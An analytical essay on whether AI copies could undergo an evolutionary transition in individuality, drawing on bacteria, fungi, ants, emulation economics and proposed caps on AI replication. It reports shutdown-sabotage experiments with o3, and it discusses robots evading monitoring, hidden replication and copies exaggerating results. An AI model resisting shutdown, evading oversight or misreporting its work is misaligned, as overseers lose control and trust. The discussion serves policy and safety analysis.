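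Partners can also stay together without cooperating if something else makes them reproduce together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal numbers of both into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well.

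When the researchers chose wells at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster than the red, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, both strains survived. Neither strain did anything for the other, but they shared a fate because wells containing only one strain were not chosen. This shared fate came entirely from the researchers' selection, so the experiment does not show that the strains had become one individual. Rainey expects continued selection to favour mutants that interact in ways that keep the mixture even.

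Partners that reproduce together can still be unequal. The nucleus can largely determine how many mitochondria a cell has by controlling when they divide. Zachar and Boza note that one could describe modern eukaryotes as simply exploiting their mitochondria. Yet mitochondria have descendants whenever their cells do, so a partner can lose nearly all control and still be very successful in evolutionary terms.

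### Fusion between similar individuals

A nucleus and a mitochondrion do different jobs, so neither can replace the other. When two individuals of the same species fuse, however, either one's cells can replace the other's in the eggs or spores, and the two can compete inside a single body.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, studied fusion between colonies of the mould *Neurospora crassa*. It grows as a network of filaments, and its nuclei can move through much of the network, so they compete for places in the spores. The researchers grew 16 lines for 31 rounds, spreading spores densely on fresh food each time. In eight lines, neighbouring colonies could fuse. The other eight started from a mutant that couldn't fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony.

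Spore production fell in every line that could fuse, to about a third of its original level on average, but did not change significantly in lines that could not fuse. All eight fusing lines contained cheats, most of which produced more than their share of spores when mixed with the original strain. The cheats did badly when grown alone, and one produced only about 1/64 as many spores as its ancestor.

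In *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021) sequenced the cheats and found mutations in fusion genes in all eight lines. The cheats needed fusion to exploit their neighbours, and although they rarely started one themselves, normal filaments still fused with them. Filaments with many normal nuclei kept joining the network that gathers food, while those with many cheat nuclei were more likely to grow into the air and make spores.

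A strain lacking one of these genes, *soft*, had an advantage only when it made up less than about 30% of the mixture. Above that level, the network broke into separate pieces, and the pieces with more normal nuclei produced more spores. The cheats had destroyed the connections they depended on, which restored selection among colonies. This helps explain why cheats completely took over only one of the eight lines, even after ten more rounds.

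A weakness of the comparison between the two sets of lines is that the mutant in the non-fusing lines had already lost the ability that the cheats lost, so it could not have evolved the same kind of cheating. Better evidence comes from direct competitions in which cheats gained no advantage over strains that rejected fusion with them.

Many fungi reject colonies that are not close relatives. *Regulated cell death in fungi from a comparative immunology perspective* (Daskalov, 2025) explains that when incompatible colonies fuse, the joined cells seal themselves off from both colonies and die. This reduces cheating and keeps out viruses. In the fungus that causes chestnut blight, a difference in one of the recognition systems can cut virus transmission by 80%.

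The colonial sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* has a simpler rule. *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity* (De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena, 2025) reports that two colonies fuse if they share at least one version of a particular stretch of DNA, and that most populations have more than 300 versions. If 300 versions were equally common, two unrelated colonies would have about a 1.3% chance of being compatible. Two full siblings whose parents had four different versions between them would have a 75% chance.

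A colony that fuses with the wrong partner may produce the partner's offspring instead of its own, because the stem cells that make eggs and sperm travel through the shared blood vessels. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes fused colonies that researchers separated after only a few days. Some continued to produce their former partner's offspring, and in a few cases all of a colony's offspring came from the partner's cells.

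Similar AI copies that merged their memory and files could face the same problem if a developer chose successors by individual score. A copy could then score higher by using everyone's notes without spending time writing its own.

### Three routes to a human-AI individual

Humans and AI are at least as unlike as the archaeon and the bacterium. But AI did not begin as an independent lineage, because people made it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey uses "autogenic" for transitions in which a lineage produces a new component that later becomes part of a larger individual. Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might form one:

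| Route | How it would work | Would the human-AI composite have its own descendants? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent AI | AI systems last and improve without reproducing, and affect which people have more children | No |
| Replicating AI | AI lineages that reproduce on their own form lasting partnerships with people | Yes, if they become reliably coupled |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' | Yes |

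On the first route, humans would still be the only ones reproducing. Rainey considers an extreme case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI, but still no human-AI composite would produce another.

On the second route, humans and AI lineages could have conflicting interests, so their partnership might need policing, penalties or a choice of partners. The model of Lynch and colleagues suggests that it would also need limits on how easily an AI lineage can move from one person to another. A lineage that moved easily would not depend on any one person's success, so selection could favour exploiting its users.

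The third route does not require AI to reproduce by itself. In a 2023 paper, Rainey imagines a law under which every child would receive a device containing a copy of the information and algorithms on a parent's device. Parents already do some of this when they pass on old phones or share subscriptions. Rainey suggests that inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria. If families with some combinations of human and AI traits had more children, those combinations would spread.

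A practical difficulty is that AI changes much faster than human generations turn over. A child's system might begin as a copy of a parent's, but its developer could replace the underlying model dozens of times before the child had children. If every family received the same updates, most inherited differences between their systems would disappear. Selection could then act only on whatever personal memories and settings survived. Rainey acknowledges that outside influence would be hard to avoid and worries that governments or religious groups could use such a system to control behaviour.

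Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg suggested that humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs in AI's influence on education, careers and the choice of partners, and in people's growing dependence on it. These are signs of dependence but not of joint inheritance, so they fit the first route better than the other two.

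Humans would then be in the position of the mitochondria. Rainey argues in the 2026 paper that having created AI would not protect people from this, because selection on the composite would favour whichever part was better at coordinating it. Hochberg says this would not necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. However, people who value their own autonomy would find little comfort in the stability of the whole.

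### Testing a merger of two AI lineages

Two AI lineages could also combine. Three questions help distinguish a merger from a business arrangement. Does each successor inherit both parts together? Does one part's success or failure determine the other's? Can anything in the system stop one part from gaining at the expense of the whole?

| | Shared inheritance | Common fate | Way to settle conflicts |
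| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes | The nucleus controls the division of mitochondria |
| Fused mould colonies | No, nuclei compete for places in spores | Partly | Limited once fusion has succeeded |
| AI models working under a contract | No | Only while the contract lasts | Negotiation, courts or ending the contract |
| AI models always trained and released together | Yes | Yes, if nobody uses either one separately | The developer's decisions |

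Suppose one company's model plans software projects and another company's model writes the code. The models may work well together, and the companies may earn money only when customers use both. But each company keeps its own model's weights and trains its own successor, and either could find another partner. Zachar and Boza note that even microbes that seem unable to live without each other may separate if another source supplies what they need. Similarly, the planning model's company could switch to a rival coding model that accepted the same instructions.

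Release records would show whether the planning model and the coding model had a joint lineage. If ten successive versions of the system all descended from both models, the pair would have reproduced as a unit. If the operator had instead replaced the coding model with a rival's four times, the planning model would have had a series of partners. A developer can also average the weights of two compatible models, but this resembles two parents producing one offspring, since both models can still have other successors.

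Sharing thoughts would not be enough to merge two lineages. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) considers how artificial connections between brains might merge two or more minds into one. Two AI systems could similarly share every memory and make all their decisions together, but still have separate descendants if their developers copied and updated them separately. Conversely, *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) argues that a human-AI composite with some of the properties of an evolutionary individual would still need further kinds of organisation to count as one mind.

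The strongest case in the table is a pair of models that a developer always trains and releases together. Even in this case, the two models' success could become less closely linked if the developer also sold one of them for use in other companies' systems. That model's success would then depend partly on how many systems adopted it, much as a bacterium that moves between hosts depends less on any one of them. The developer might start to train it for those other customers, and the original pair might work somewhat less well as a result.

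Absorption may be more likely than a lasting merger. The host cell still needs its mitochondria, but software has fewer functions that can't be moved from one component to another. A company could train its planning model on the coding model's output until the planning model could write the code itself, and then stop using the coding model. The planning model's lineage would continue with abilities acquired from the coding model, whose weights would have no successors in the system.

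## Whether a limit on copies makes integration pay

An early argument that software would form superorganisms assumed that copying would be easy and unlimited. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered brain emulations, programs that model a human brain closely enough to do its work. Shulman expected competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

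### Superorganisms made of copies

Most of the gains come from members that don't object to deletion. How well people work depends on how tired, distracted or bored they are. The owner of an emulation could save it at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the owner could save a new state once the emulation had learned what the job required.

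Experiments could bring larger gains. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest. Some methods would work only on the emulation they were developed for, so other lineages could not simply adopt them.

Restarts would also keep the members loyal. All copies of a saved emulation begin with the same motives, which the owner could check with psychological tests and staged situations. If each copy accepted deletion after a limited time, its values would have little chance to change.

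Shulman expected such groups to spread through the market. Owners would keep adding copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers. Emulations that put their own survival first would not earn enough to keep running. A country could forbid this, but it might fall behind countries that did not.

A superorganism could also limit its own reproduction. If every copy of an improved emulation reproduced as much as it could, wages would fall and the lineage would lose most of the profit from the improvement. Members with shared values could keep their numbers down without courts to enforce a patent. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to other intelligent programs and compared the resulting groups to insect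 colonies and multicellular bodies.

AI systems might resist deletion. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Some models resisted more when told that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Models might therefore resist a restart from a saved file less than a final shutdown, though newer models may behave differently.

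### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman had used, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that groups can coordinate without sharing values, and that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Brains are more unified than families, and firms more than nations, which suggests that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. Hanson also doubts that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Copies that adapt to different work may change their values as they learn, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

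Restarting every copy from a single version has another disadvantage, because copies learn different things in different jobs and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned. The version with the best average performance could be much worse at each job than a copy that specialized in it.

Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains at less cost. Farmers have long faced starvation when their land produced too little, and they did not need to share values with their neighbours. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay. Emulations would need property rights anyway for protection from other lineages, so extending those rights to dealings between copies of the same emulation would cost little.

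Hanson accepts that many workers would be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate. But this implies organisations somewhat larger than today's, and gives them no reason to keep growing.

The objection about specialists is weaker for AI models than for emulations, because a developer can train one model on the work of many specialised copies. The point about contracts matters more, but it takes a different form because AI copies generally own nothing, and a developer can assign their work and shut them down without their consent. Developers can therefore get many of the gains by giving orders, even if the copies share no values.

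### What a cap would take away

A copy cap would remove some of the advantages that Shulman described but leave others:

| Advantage | What it requires | Under a cap on running copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restarting from the best state | Deleting one copy before starting the next | Remains |
| Stable values | Frequent restarts | Remains |
| Mass experiments | Thousands of copies at once | Much slower |
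| Restraint in reproduction | Members that agree to hold back | Mostly redundant, because the cap restrains everyone |

A lineage limited to 100 copies running at once would need 100 weeks to test 10,000 variants for a week each, even if it did nothing else. It could still restart copies, because restarting doesn't raise the number running at once. But a limit on how many copies it could start would make restarts scarce too.

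A cap would also weaken the competition behind Shulman's argument. If copies were scarce, their wages could stay well above the cost of hardware, and a slightly less productive lineage could survive. But if owners could buy and sell places under the cap, the most productive lineages would bid up the price until others could not afford it. So if a cap favours integration, it must do so mainly because places are scarce, which is nearly the opposite of Shulman's reason.

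### Proposals to restrict AI replication

Most proposals restrict who may approve a copy but don't limit how many copies may run. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of international meetings on AI safety, calls for a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban would cover exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. World Economic Forum (2025) lists "no self-replication" as a possible red line without endorsing it. The campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks an international agreement, and eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives replication without human intervention as an example of what the agreement would prohibit. Under rules like these, a company could still approve a million copies, so it would have no new reason to integrate them.

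Other proposals would make replication easier to control or trace. Müller and colleagues would "gate replication" and treat variants of a model as genetic material, and Rana and Singh would require agent variants to be signed and revocable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every copy when it is made and banning unregistered copying. Such a register would not limit the number of copies, but it could supply the count that a cap needs.

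*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes something closer to a cap, though for physical robots that reproduce and evolve. One or a few central facilities would build all new robots, track their numbers, and limit daily production if necessary. A daily limit would favour longer-lasting robots. If a facility builds ten robots a day, the population settles at 1,000 if each lasts 100 days and at 2,000 if each lasts 200. The paper warns that robots might also evolve ways around the controls, for example by no longer sharing the data people use to monitor them.

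Companies that deploy agents can also set limits themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on the number of agents and on their resources among the available controls. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead suggests limiting how much agency developers may build into a system, and compares this limit to proposed treaties that would cap the computing power used in training. Limits on capability or computing power would work against any tendency for a cap on copies to produce fewer, larger systems.

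As of early December 2026, no government appears to have capped the number of running AI copies. Blycha and colleagues wrote in November that the law left the risks from groups of agents and from self-replication largely unmanaged. A California law in force since January does not limit copying, but it prevents people who develop, modify or use AI from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*).

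### From a cap to integration

The claim that a copy cap would push AI lineages towards large integrated systems is therefore an inference about a rule that nobody has tried. It depends on five premises:

1. Lineages would run more copies than the cap allows, and cannot evade it.
2. The rule leaves them free to use more computing power.
3. Joining copies into one system reduces the number that count towards the cap.
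4. Joined copies produce more than the same number of larger, separate copies would.
5. Lineages that integrate survive longer, grow faster or leave more successors, and their successors inherit the integration.

The first premise is plausible for a low cap. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts about computer systems that have experiences, argues that anyone able to create such systems would soon run thousands to millions of copies. Training costs far more than running a copy, so a developer that can afford the training can afford many copies. The same reasoning applies to AI systems without experiences. But the report suggests that a lack of capital or the cost of monitoring could limit the number of copies. A cap above that limit would have no effect.

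Evading the limit could also be easier than integrating. Blycha and colleagues note that AI models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres. A lineage that could run hidden copies on other machines would have less reason to rebuild its visible copies as one system.

A limit on copies alone would leave computing power available, but a government worried enough to limit copies might well limit computing power too. If it did both, the lineage could neither multiply nor grow, and would gain only by using its computing power more efficiently. Integration might help with that, but so might better chips or shorter programs.

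A developer could link its copies to satisfy a limit and separate them again when the rule changed. This business decision would become an evolutionary change only if selection favoured integration, which would require integrated lineages to do better than others over several versions. They would not need extra copies to do so, since growth can partly replace copying.

### What fewer copies would cost

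A simple formula shows how much a lineage might lose under a cap. Suppose that a copy with computing power c produces c^a, where a measures how well one copy uses extra computing power. If n equal copies share a total computing power of C, each has C/n, and together they produce:

n × (C/n)^a = n^(1−a) × C^a

When a is 1, doubling a copy's computing power doubles its output, so it makes no difference how many copies share the total. When a is less than 1, many small copies produce more than a few large ones. The formula is only an illustration, and the values of a below are assumptions. Cutting a lineage from 1,000 copies to 10 while keeping its computing power the same would have these effects:

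| Value of a | Output that remains | Computing power needed to restore the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | 40% | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.95 | 79% | 1.3 times as much |
| 1 | 100% | No more |

With a = 0.8, the lineage loses about 60% of its output. It could recover this output by running 100 parallel workers inside each of its ten permitted copies, if the rule counted each group of workers as one copy. This would increase output as long as linking the workers wasted less than about 60% of what they produced. With a = 0.95, the waste would have to stay below 21%.

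The incentive to integrate is therefore strongest when large copies are poor substitutes for many small ones, because otherwise the lineage can run ten large copies and lose little. When a is greater than 1, the lineage would choose a few large copies even without a cap.

Running larger copies would not start a transition in individuality, because such a transition requires the former copies to continue as parts of the larger system.

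The value of a would also depend on the kind of work. A hundred copies can search a hundred archives at once, while one large copy might have to search them one at a time, so a would be low. Extra copies are less useful for checking answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would probably make the same errors even more often, so a lineage that used most of its copies to check one another might lose little under a cap.

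### What counts as one

Suppose that two lineages have equal computing power and each has reached a limit of 100. Whether they gain by merging, or by joining their own copies together, depends on what the rule counts:

| Rule | If the two lineages merge | What the rule rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 copies per lineage | Their limit falls from 200 copies to 100 | Splitting into more lineages |
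| 100 integrated systems per lineage | Their limit falls from 200 systems to 100, but a system can contain any number of copies | Joining copies into systems |
| A total cap on copies | They keep their 200 copies | Larger copies |
| A total cap on integrated systems | They keep 200 places, and free some by joining systems together | Joining systems, even across lineages |

When the rule counts every copy in each lineage, merging by itself lowers total output. With a = 0.8, the merged lineage would produce about 13% less than the two did separately, because the same computing power would be spread over half as many copies. Merging would increase total output only if combining the lineages' abilities raised the merged lineage's output by more than 15%. Conversely, a lineage that split into ten, each with its own allowance of 100 copies, could produce 58% more with the same computing power.

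Regulators would need to decide when a new lineage begins, because a developer could retrain a model slightly, rename it, and claim another 100 places. Descent among AI systems is a matter of degree, so any dividing line would be partly arbitrary.

Counting each integrated system as one copy reverses the incentive. A lineage with 100 copies could link them all into one system and then start 99 more like it, giving it 10,000 copies in total. If linking the copies added no overhead, output would rise about 2.5 times with no extra computing power. The argument that caps encourage integration works best under this rule, but the rule would hardly limit the number of copies.

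A total cap on copies neither penalises nor directly rewards a merger. A lineage that can't get more places under the cap can still give each copy more computing power. With a = 0.8, doubling its computing power raises output by 74%, while doubling its places raises it by only 15%. Lineages would therefore compete mainly for computing power, and would have little reason to join their copies if each part still counted towards the cap.

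Even counting copies is hard. Arbel and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether the result is one agent or 18, and whether the agents from other companies that helped should count too. Counting machines would not answer this, because one conversation with a language model can run on many chips in different places.

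*Law at the Speed of AI* defines an AI agent to include both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together. A group of 100 copies could therefore count as 100 agents, as one, or as 101. That ambiguity may be acceptable when deciding who is liable for harm, but a cap on copies would need a single count. The count can also be wrong when a supervising agent stops and the agents it started keep running, a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "orphaned instances".

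If a copy means an instance with its own working state, a developer could give 100 instances a shared memory and argue that they have only one working state and so count as one copy. The instances might still do separate jobs and work well alone, in which case the developer would have integrated them mainly to satisfy the regulator.

### Companies as the counted unit

The closest published argument to the idea that a cap on copies leads to integration concerns scarce resources inside a company. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI manager would hold a digital key to the A-corp's assets and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100.

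Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would come to behave like single agents. AI systems need computing power to do anything, so a manager would share full control only with systems it expected to have the same goals. Some managers would misjudge this, and their A-corps would waste their assets, run out of computing power and fail. The survivors would tend to be those that pursued one coherent set of goals. A new copy would also use computing power that the original could otherwise have used.

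This supports the idea that scarcity can favour coordination within a boundary, but it does not show that a copy cap would do the same. An A-corp can contain any number of copies but has limited money and computing power. Its lower-level workers can also keep different goals and work for a share of the resources, much as Hanson expects emulations to work under contracts. They would not need to lose the ability to work elsewhere, a loss that mutual dependence requires.

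The argument also depends on AI systems not creating a new A-corp for every copy. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one, and the trouble of running them all, to discourage this. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre expect the opposite, according to Markovic. They imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group challenges the regulators in court and moves assets to existing and newly created sister companies. The question may soon be practical, since a draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies, and Argentina's president has proposed a new category of non-human corporation.

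Which of these predictions is right probably depends on whose assets a court can take. Suppose a group has $10 million and a court can take only the assets of the company that broke the law. Splitting the group into 100 equal companies would reduce the most it could lose when one company breaks the law from $10 million to $100,000. At $1,000 per registration, the split would cost $100,000 in all. That is cheap protection, but it would be worth much less if courts treated the sister companies as one or made the owners pay. Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already hold owners liable when a company has too little capital or serves to hide fraud.

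The same reasoning applies to a cap of 100 copies per company. If new companies are cheap to set up and regulators treat each one separately, a developer can run another 100 copies whenever it wants by forming another company, so it has no need to integrate any of them.

### How a test of unity could favour dependence

A rule that counts integrated systems needs a test of what counts as one system, and developers would design their systems to pass it. If the test were shared weights, every copy of a model would belong to one system, and the cap would limit only the number of different models. If the test were shared memory, developers could connect many otherwise independent copies to a common store.

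A stricter test would count a group as one copy only if its parts stopped working when separated. Developers would then gain by making copies that could not work alone. This would reward the mutual dependence that West and colleagues require of a new individual, but it would also make a badly behaved system harder to break up and reuse. A regulator who wanted to avoid that could count every instance that is able to run alone, whether or not it is joined to others.

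## Whether selection stops or moves to the collectives

If AI copies became so closely integrated that they stopped competing with one another, the within-collective term of the Price equation would be zero. The between-collective term could still be large, because some integrated systems might do better than others. Under a cap that fills every place, selection among them requires four things:

- Several systems exist.
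- They differ in ways that their successors inherit.
- The differences affect how well they do.
- Some systems close, and successors of others take their places.

Turnover is not one of Lewontin's conditions. It matters here because a successful system cannot leave a successor until a place becomes free.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose ten integrated AI systems provide the same service, and a cap allows no more than ten. Some of them keep spare computing power for emergencies. Each year one system closes and a copy of another takes its place. If systems with reserves close less often, reserves will tend to become more common.

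If all ten systems kept the same reserves, closures would continue but would not change the share of systems with reserves. The systems would probably soon diverge, since each would build up its own memory and receive its own updates. Any new inherited difference that affected survival would restart selection.

If the systems differed but did not pass on their differences, success would have no lasting effect. Animal breeders use a simple equation for this:

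change in the next generation's average = heritability × how far the chosen parents exceed the average

Suppose the systems chosen for copying keep reserves 10 percentage points above the average, and their copies replace the whole population. If heritability is 0.3, average reserves rise by 3 points. If the larger reserves came from a cheap local electricity contract that the copies cannot use, heritability is zero and the average does not rise.

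A regulator could choose at random which AI systems to shut down and which ones people may copy. A system's traits would then have no effect on its success, and the mix of systems would change only by drift. This would stop selection for systems that are good at staying in use, but it would also preserve unsafe systems as often as safe ones.

Without turnover, the share of systems with reserves would stay the same. Selection could still act through differences in growth, or among the parts of each system if they were not fully integrated.

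If only one system existed, there would be no selection among systems. With two or three, selection is possible, but luck strongly influences the result.

### Luck among a few collectives

The Moran model, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, shows how much the number of collectives matters. The population has a fixed size, N. In each round, one member leaves a copy of itself, and fitter members have a proportionally greater chance of being the one. The copy then takes the place of a member chosen at random. If one member has a new trait that makes it r times as fit as the others, the chance that its descendants eventually fill every place is:

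(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If the trait makes no difference, the chance is 1/N. For small advantages and disadvantages, the model gives these chances of taking over:

| Number of collectives | 5% advantage | No effect | 5% disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 12% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Among ten collectives, a helpful trait is only slightly more likely to take over than a useless one. Among 1,000, it is about 48 times as likely. With few collectives, change therefore still happens, but its direction is much less predictable.

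A small population also produces fewer new traits. If every collective is equally likely to produce one, 1,000 collectives produce 100 times as many as ten do. Traits with a 5% advantage then take over about 39 times as often per generation in the larger population, where a generation is the time in which a population has as many replacements as members.

Harmful traits are a bigger problem. Most random changes to a working system probably make it worse. If traits with a 5% disadvantage arise ten times as often as traits with a 5% advantage, then among ten collectives, about six harmful traits would take over for every helpful one. Among 1,000 collectives, practically no harmful traits would take over. A group of only a few large AI systems could thus get worse over time even if the better ones always had a slight advantage. Developers can test changes before adopting them, but this would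 help only with faults that the tests detect.

Luck matters less when differences in fitness are large. A trait that doubles fitness takes over a population of ten about half the time. AI systems can differ this much because one new training method may make a system far better than its rivals.

Turnover determines how long all this takes. When a trait with no effect spreads to all ten places, it takes 90 rounds on average. That is 90 years at one round a year, or less than two years at one round a week. Ten AI systems that were rarely shut down might therefore show no effect of selection for decades.

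### Ant supercolonies

In Argentine ants, a few enormous collectives, called supercolonies, have taken the place of many small ones. Workers, young and queens mix freely among a supercolony's many nests, whereas in most ant species workers attack ants from other colonies.

For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected Argentine ants from 33 places along 6,000 kilometres of coast in southern Europe, where people had accidentally introduced the species. They paired workers from different nests in a small vial for ten minutes. Workers from 30 of the places never fought one another, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. Those from the other three places, all in eastern Spain, were also peaceful among themselves. But when the researchers paired workers from the two groups, at least one died in 235 of 241 trials.

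Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other after 18 months in the laboratory, when every worker had grown up in the same conditions, so they evidently recognised one another by inherited cues. The larger supercolony contained millions of nests and billions of workers, and Giraud and colleagues called it the largest cooperative unit ever recorded.

Such cooperation is hard to explain because nestmates in a supercolony are no more closely related than ants picked at random from it, so workers mostly raise unrelated young. Giraud and colleagues therefore expected supercolonies to be unstable. A mutation that made larvae develop into queens instead of workers could spread through the nests, leaving fewer and fewer workers to feed the colony.

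Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, found that the ants also form supercolonies in their native range, again with nestmates that are effectively unrelated. Supercolonies therefore did not first arise after the ants reached Europe, as the earlier researchers had thought. The native supercolonies were only 25 to 500 metres wide, however, so many lived close together.

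These small supercolonies meet the conditions for selection among collectives quite well. Queens mate in or near their home nest and rarely, if ever, join another supercolony, so inherited differences between supercolonies persist. Pedersen and colleagues found that 73% of the variation in a mitochondrial gene lay between supercolonies in the same area and 13% within them.

Turnover is also fast. Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range*, found 11 supercolonies along a three-kilometre line. By comparing samples from 1999 and 2005, they estimated that other supercolonies replaced about a third of them each year. At that rate, only about one of the 11 would last six years.

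Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this turnover protects cooperation, because when a selfish mutation spreads through a supercolony and weakens it, more cooperative neighbours can take over its territory. Two nestmates may also be no more closely related than average for their supercolony, but still be more closely related to each other than to ants from neighbouring supercolonies. In *The evolutionary puzzle of supercolonies*, d'Ettorre (2022) explains that this makes their cooperation easier to account for if supercolonies compete.

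The explanation is plausible, but the survey shows only that supercolonies disappear quickly, not that selfish mutations are the reason. Floods could also destroy them, and if floods struck cooperative and selfish supercolonies equally often, the turnover would be drift.

Ant supercolonies have few rivals in the places where they have been introduced. The dominant Argentine ant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California probably come from one introduction and are not aggressive to each other, according to earlier research cited in *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, a study of a different ant in the United States. They are in effect one supercolony on three continents. If a selfish mutation spread through it, there would be few competitors nearby to replace it.

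For this reason Helanterä, Strassmann and colleagues (2009), in *Unicolonial ants*, consider very large supercolonies an "evolutionary dead end". They expect worker behaviour to deteriorate even without a selfish mutation. Selection normally maintains good workers because workers help relatives that carry the same genes. Once workers no longer help relatives, harmful mutations in worker behaviour can build up.

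Their main evidence is the ant family tree. Species with supercolonies appear in many parts of it, but on scattered twigs rather than whole branches. This suggests that supercolonies have evolved many times without lasting long enough to produce large groups of species. The pattern does not show that they collapsed, because some lineages may have gone back to ordinary colonies. Such a return is possible, since *Formica exsecta* forms supercolonies in only some populations, as d'Ettorre notes.

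A large supercolony may also be able to avoid the problem. If ants move only short distances, neighbours remain related. Workers may favour kin, or help close relatives when young and move to other nests later. But Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of local family groups in six introduced populations of Argentine ants, so these mechanisms probably don't explain why that species still cooperates. ScienceNordic's *Ants in supercolonies defy evolution* says that the supercolony left South America more than 100 years ago. It has thrived since, but a century is too short to test a prediction about evolutionary decline.

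Supercolonies are not clearly individuals. In the 2022 review *Supercolonies of ants*, Helanterä finds no clear functional organisation above local groups of nests. Ants in distant nests never meet, so they cannot divide work among themselves. A collective can therefore spread very widely with peace among its parts but little integration. In *Are ant supercolonies crucibles of a new major transition in evolution?* (2014), Kennedy, Uller and Helanterä discuss what would have to change for supercolonies to become individuals.

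A worldwide network of AI copies could have the same weakness. Suppose that copies get more computing power when they exaggerate their results, and that new copies inherit their habits. If 100 networks competed, customers could leave those where exaggeration had become common. If one network had absorbed the rest, customers would have no alternative, and exaggeration could spread until the service stopped working. Developers could correct the fault, as nobody does for the ants, but they would have no unaffected network for comparison.

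### Companies that rarely have offspring

Companies easily meet some of the conditions, since they differ, compete and often close, but few have offspring. Schönfeldt (2026), in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, gives the practical reason that training people and transferring an organisation's structure take a lot of resources. A successful company usually grows instead, and when a company fails, an existing rival or a new founder takes its customers.

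A simple example shows what is missing. Suppose there are 100 companies and half of them are careful with money. Each year 5% of the careful companies close, compared with 15% of the others. New companies fill the gaps in one of two ways:

| Share of careful companies | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders start from scratch, and half are careful | 66% | 74% | 75% |
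| Founders copy a surviving company | 75% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Careful companies become more common even without copying, because they last longer, but careless new ones keep arriving and limit the effect. Copying removes that limit and lets improvements accumulate.

Companies already inherit some things. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares their routines to genes, but points out that institutional knowledge also spreads between organisations. When competitors copy a successful routine, the companies become more alike. Selection among companies then has fewer differences to act on, though selection among routines can continue.

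Harré also splits the Price equation's within-company term into parts for people and for AI agents, and adds terms for how the success of each relates to the performance of the other. A company could do well while its AI agents competed in ways that harmed its staff. This would not show in its overall results, so someone would have to measure the two groups separately.

Rainey suggests in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that AI could make whole companies easier to copy by storing their routines and knowledge in a portable system. Rainey cares whether this creates a reliable link between parent and offspring organisations, not whether the parts began as tools.

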